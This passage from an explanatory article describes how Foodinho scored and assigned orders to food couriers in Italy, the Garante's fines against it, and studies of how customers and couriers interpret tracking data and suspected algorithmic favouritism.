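Luca: 0.45 × 2.4 + 0.55 × 4 = 3.28

Even with a perfect 5 in the other three parts, Luca would score only 3.83. Sara can therefore book before him because of where her orders came from, and she can book the best slots again.

Foodinho also rescaled the scores so that the lowest in each city became 0 and the highest 5. If all customer ratings in a city were between 4 and 5, a courier with a 4 would get a 0 despite the good rating. In 2024 the company told the authority that it wanted to stop rescaling scores this way.

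### What a refusal cost

Foodinho said that refusing an order never led to deactivation and had no effect on a courier's score or later orders. None of the score's four parts counts refusals, which supports this in a narrow sense. But a courier who often refuses orders may still lose contribution points because he delivers fewer, unless he quickly gets another order after each refusal.

Refusals could also cost riders money directly. Foodinho acknowledged that it could withdraw the "Garantito", apparently a guaranteed payment for a slot, when it had to reassign orders. It said this protected customers and did not reduce anyone's opportunities to work. Its software also listed "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating" as possible reasons for blocking an account. Foodinho said it had never used either reason in Italy, and it removed both in February 2024.

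Italian law bars platforms from excluding couriers or giving them less work for refusing orders. Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, lists that provision among those cited in the 2024 decision.

### The Garante's two decisions on Foodinho

The authority's first fine against Foodinho, in June 2021, was €2.6 million. According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the authority's objections covered both the excellence score and Jarvis, the system that assigned orders. The company could use automated decisions because it needed them to carry out its contracts with couriers, but it had not given couriers a proper way to state their view, contest a decision or get a human to intervene. The authority also ordered regular checks that the algorithms were accurate and that customer ratings did not lead to discrimination.

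The decision thus applied the rules on significant automated decisions to both scoring and order assignment, two years before the Amsterdam court applied them to matching drivers with passengers. A court in Milan annulled the decision in 2022, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case further, so the decision became final.

The second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a courier who had a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while delivering for Foodinho. The company's system then sent him an automatic message saying his account had been deactivated. The company said an employee had deactivated the account by hand to prevent misuse, and that the message was an error.

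This investigation ended in November 2024 with a €5 million fine for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The decision also dealt with facial recognition and with location tracking outside working hours, so the size of the fine is a poor measure of how unfair the score was.

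Foodinho argued that its score could not discriminate because it did not consider sex, age, ethnic origin or similar traits, even indirectly. The Garante rejected this, replying that customers' ratings can reflect how they perceive a courier and that strict measures of delivery performance can disadvantage people because of their age, sex or health. This is a convincing reason to test the score, but the Garante presented no figures showing that women or older couriers had scored lower.

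The company also maintained that people supervised the system, noting that staff could manually add places to a time slot. Adding places may have helped couriers with low scores find work, but it did not involve checking whether the scores were right. A court in Palermo found in 2023 that any human involvement came at the beginning, when someone entered data or started the system, and not at the final decision. A Turin court likewise ruled in 2024 that the scoring was fully automated and that Foodinho had to explain it to couriers.

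According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the Garante later gave Foodinho 90 more days to make the required changes because the company had described them as technically complex.

### What customers read into a dot on a map

Customer ratings made up a third of the score in Florence, so it matters what customers base them on. Customers hardly see the courier, but many follow the courier's location on a map. In *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers in China about how they interpreted this tracking data.

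Customers often judged a courier's character by how his dot moved on the tracking map. If the dot stopped, some assumed that he was dawdling or busy with another order, although he might have been waiting for the restaurant or a lift. One customer criticised a courier who had been in an area with a poor signal. Customers also treated the estimated arrival time as a promise, and mistook a bend in the route for an unauthorised detour. Their suspicions were sometimes right, since one courier admitted that some colleagues take on too many orders at once.

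Couriers knew about these suspicions and changed how they worked. One followed the app's standard route even when he knew a faster one, because he would have lost signal on the shortcut and disappeared from the customer's map. Others moved a little while waiting, or first delivered whichever order looked most likely to cause a complaint, even if it was further away. Tracking shaped their work before anyone rated them, and sometimes made deliveries slower.

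Some Chinese platforms hold the courier responsible for these complaints by default and impose a fine. In a system like Foodinho's, an unfair rating would also lower a courier's priority for later slots. Foodinho's couriers could see how many good and bad ratings they had, but not which customer or order each came from. If Luca got a bad rating because a kitchen was slow, he could only make a general complaint.

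The study relies on what people remembered and said, which Meng and colleagues did not check against actual routes or complaint records. It shows how misjudgments arise, but not how often. It also could not establish why platforms show so little context. They may want to keep the screen simple, or may not know the cause of a delay reliably enough to display it. Meng and colleagues suggest showing a range of arrival times and a short explanation, such as "waiting at elevator", but have not tested whether this would reduce complaints.

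### What couriers believe about the algorithm

Couriers have to guess at many rules that platforms do not explain, and they sometimes guess correctly. Riders in Bologna said that late cancellations counted against them, and Deliveroo confirmed this on its website. Couriers' other beliefs about the rules are much harder to check.

Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 workers in delivery, ride-hailing and home services, and 21 other people who knew the industry, for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, a study of India's gig economy. Some workers thought the apps favoured new recruits or people who worked longer hours. Many also believed that human teams, not software, ultimately decided who got which orders and how much they earned.

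Kumar and Narayanan consider this last belief mistaken because algorithms allocate the orders. But the workers have a point, since people choose the algorithms' rules. For example, someone at Glovo decided that deliveries should make up 45 percent of the score in Florence. A platform might favour new recruits to keep them from leaving, or new recruits might just be more willing to accept bad orders. The sixteen interviews can show that workers suspect favouritism, but they can't establish that it exists.

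The same applies to bonuses. Some of the people Kumar and Narayanan interviewed believed that platforms manipulated incentives. A courier might suspect, for instance, that the app sends him fewer orders when he is close to a bonus. The platform would have a motive, because it could avoid paying the bonus by giving the last order to someone else, without delaying the customer.

However, orders may slow for other reasons. A courier tends to approach a daily target late in his shift, when the dinner rush may be over. Chance also produces long waits. If orders arrive at random and average three an hour, he will wait more than 40 minutes for the next one about 14 percent of the time. If he comes within one order of a bonus every day for a week, he has a 64 percent chance of at least one such wait, and he will probably remember it better than a long wait on an ordinary afternoon.

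A platform could settle the question by using its own records to compare couriers who were one order short of a bonus with couriers who had no bonus within reach but were free in the same area at the same time, with the same kind of vehicle. If the first group consistently got fewer offers, the allocation would depend on their past deliveries and would not be content-based. Couriers could attempt a similar comparison by pooling their data, as British Uber drivers did with their trip records, but they would also need to know who else had been free nearby.
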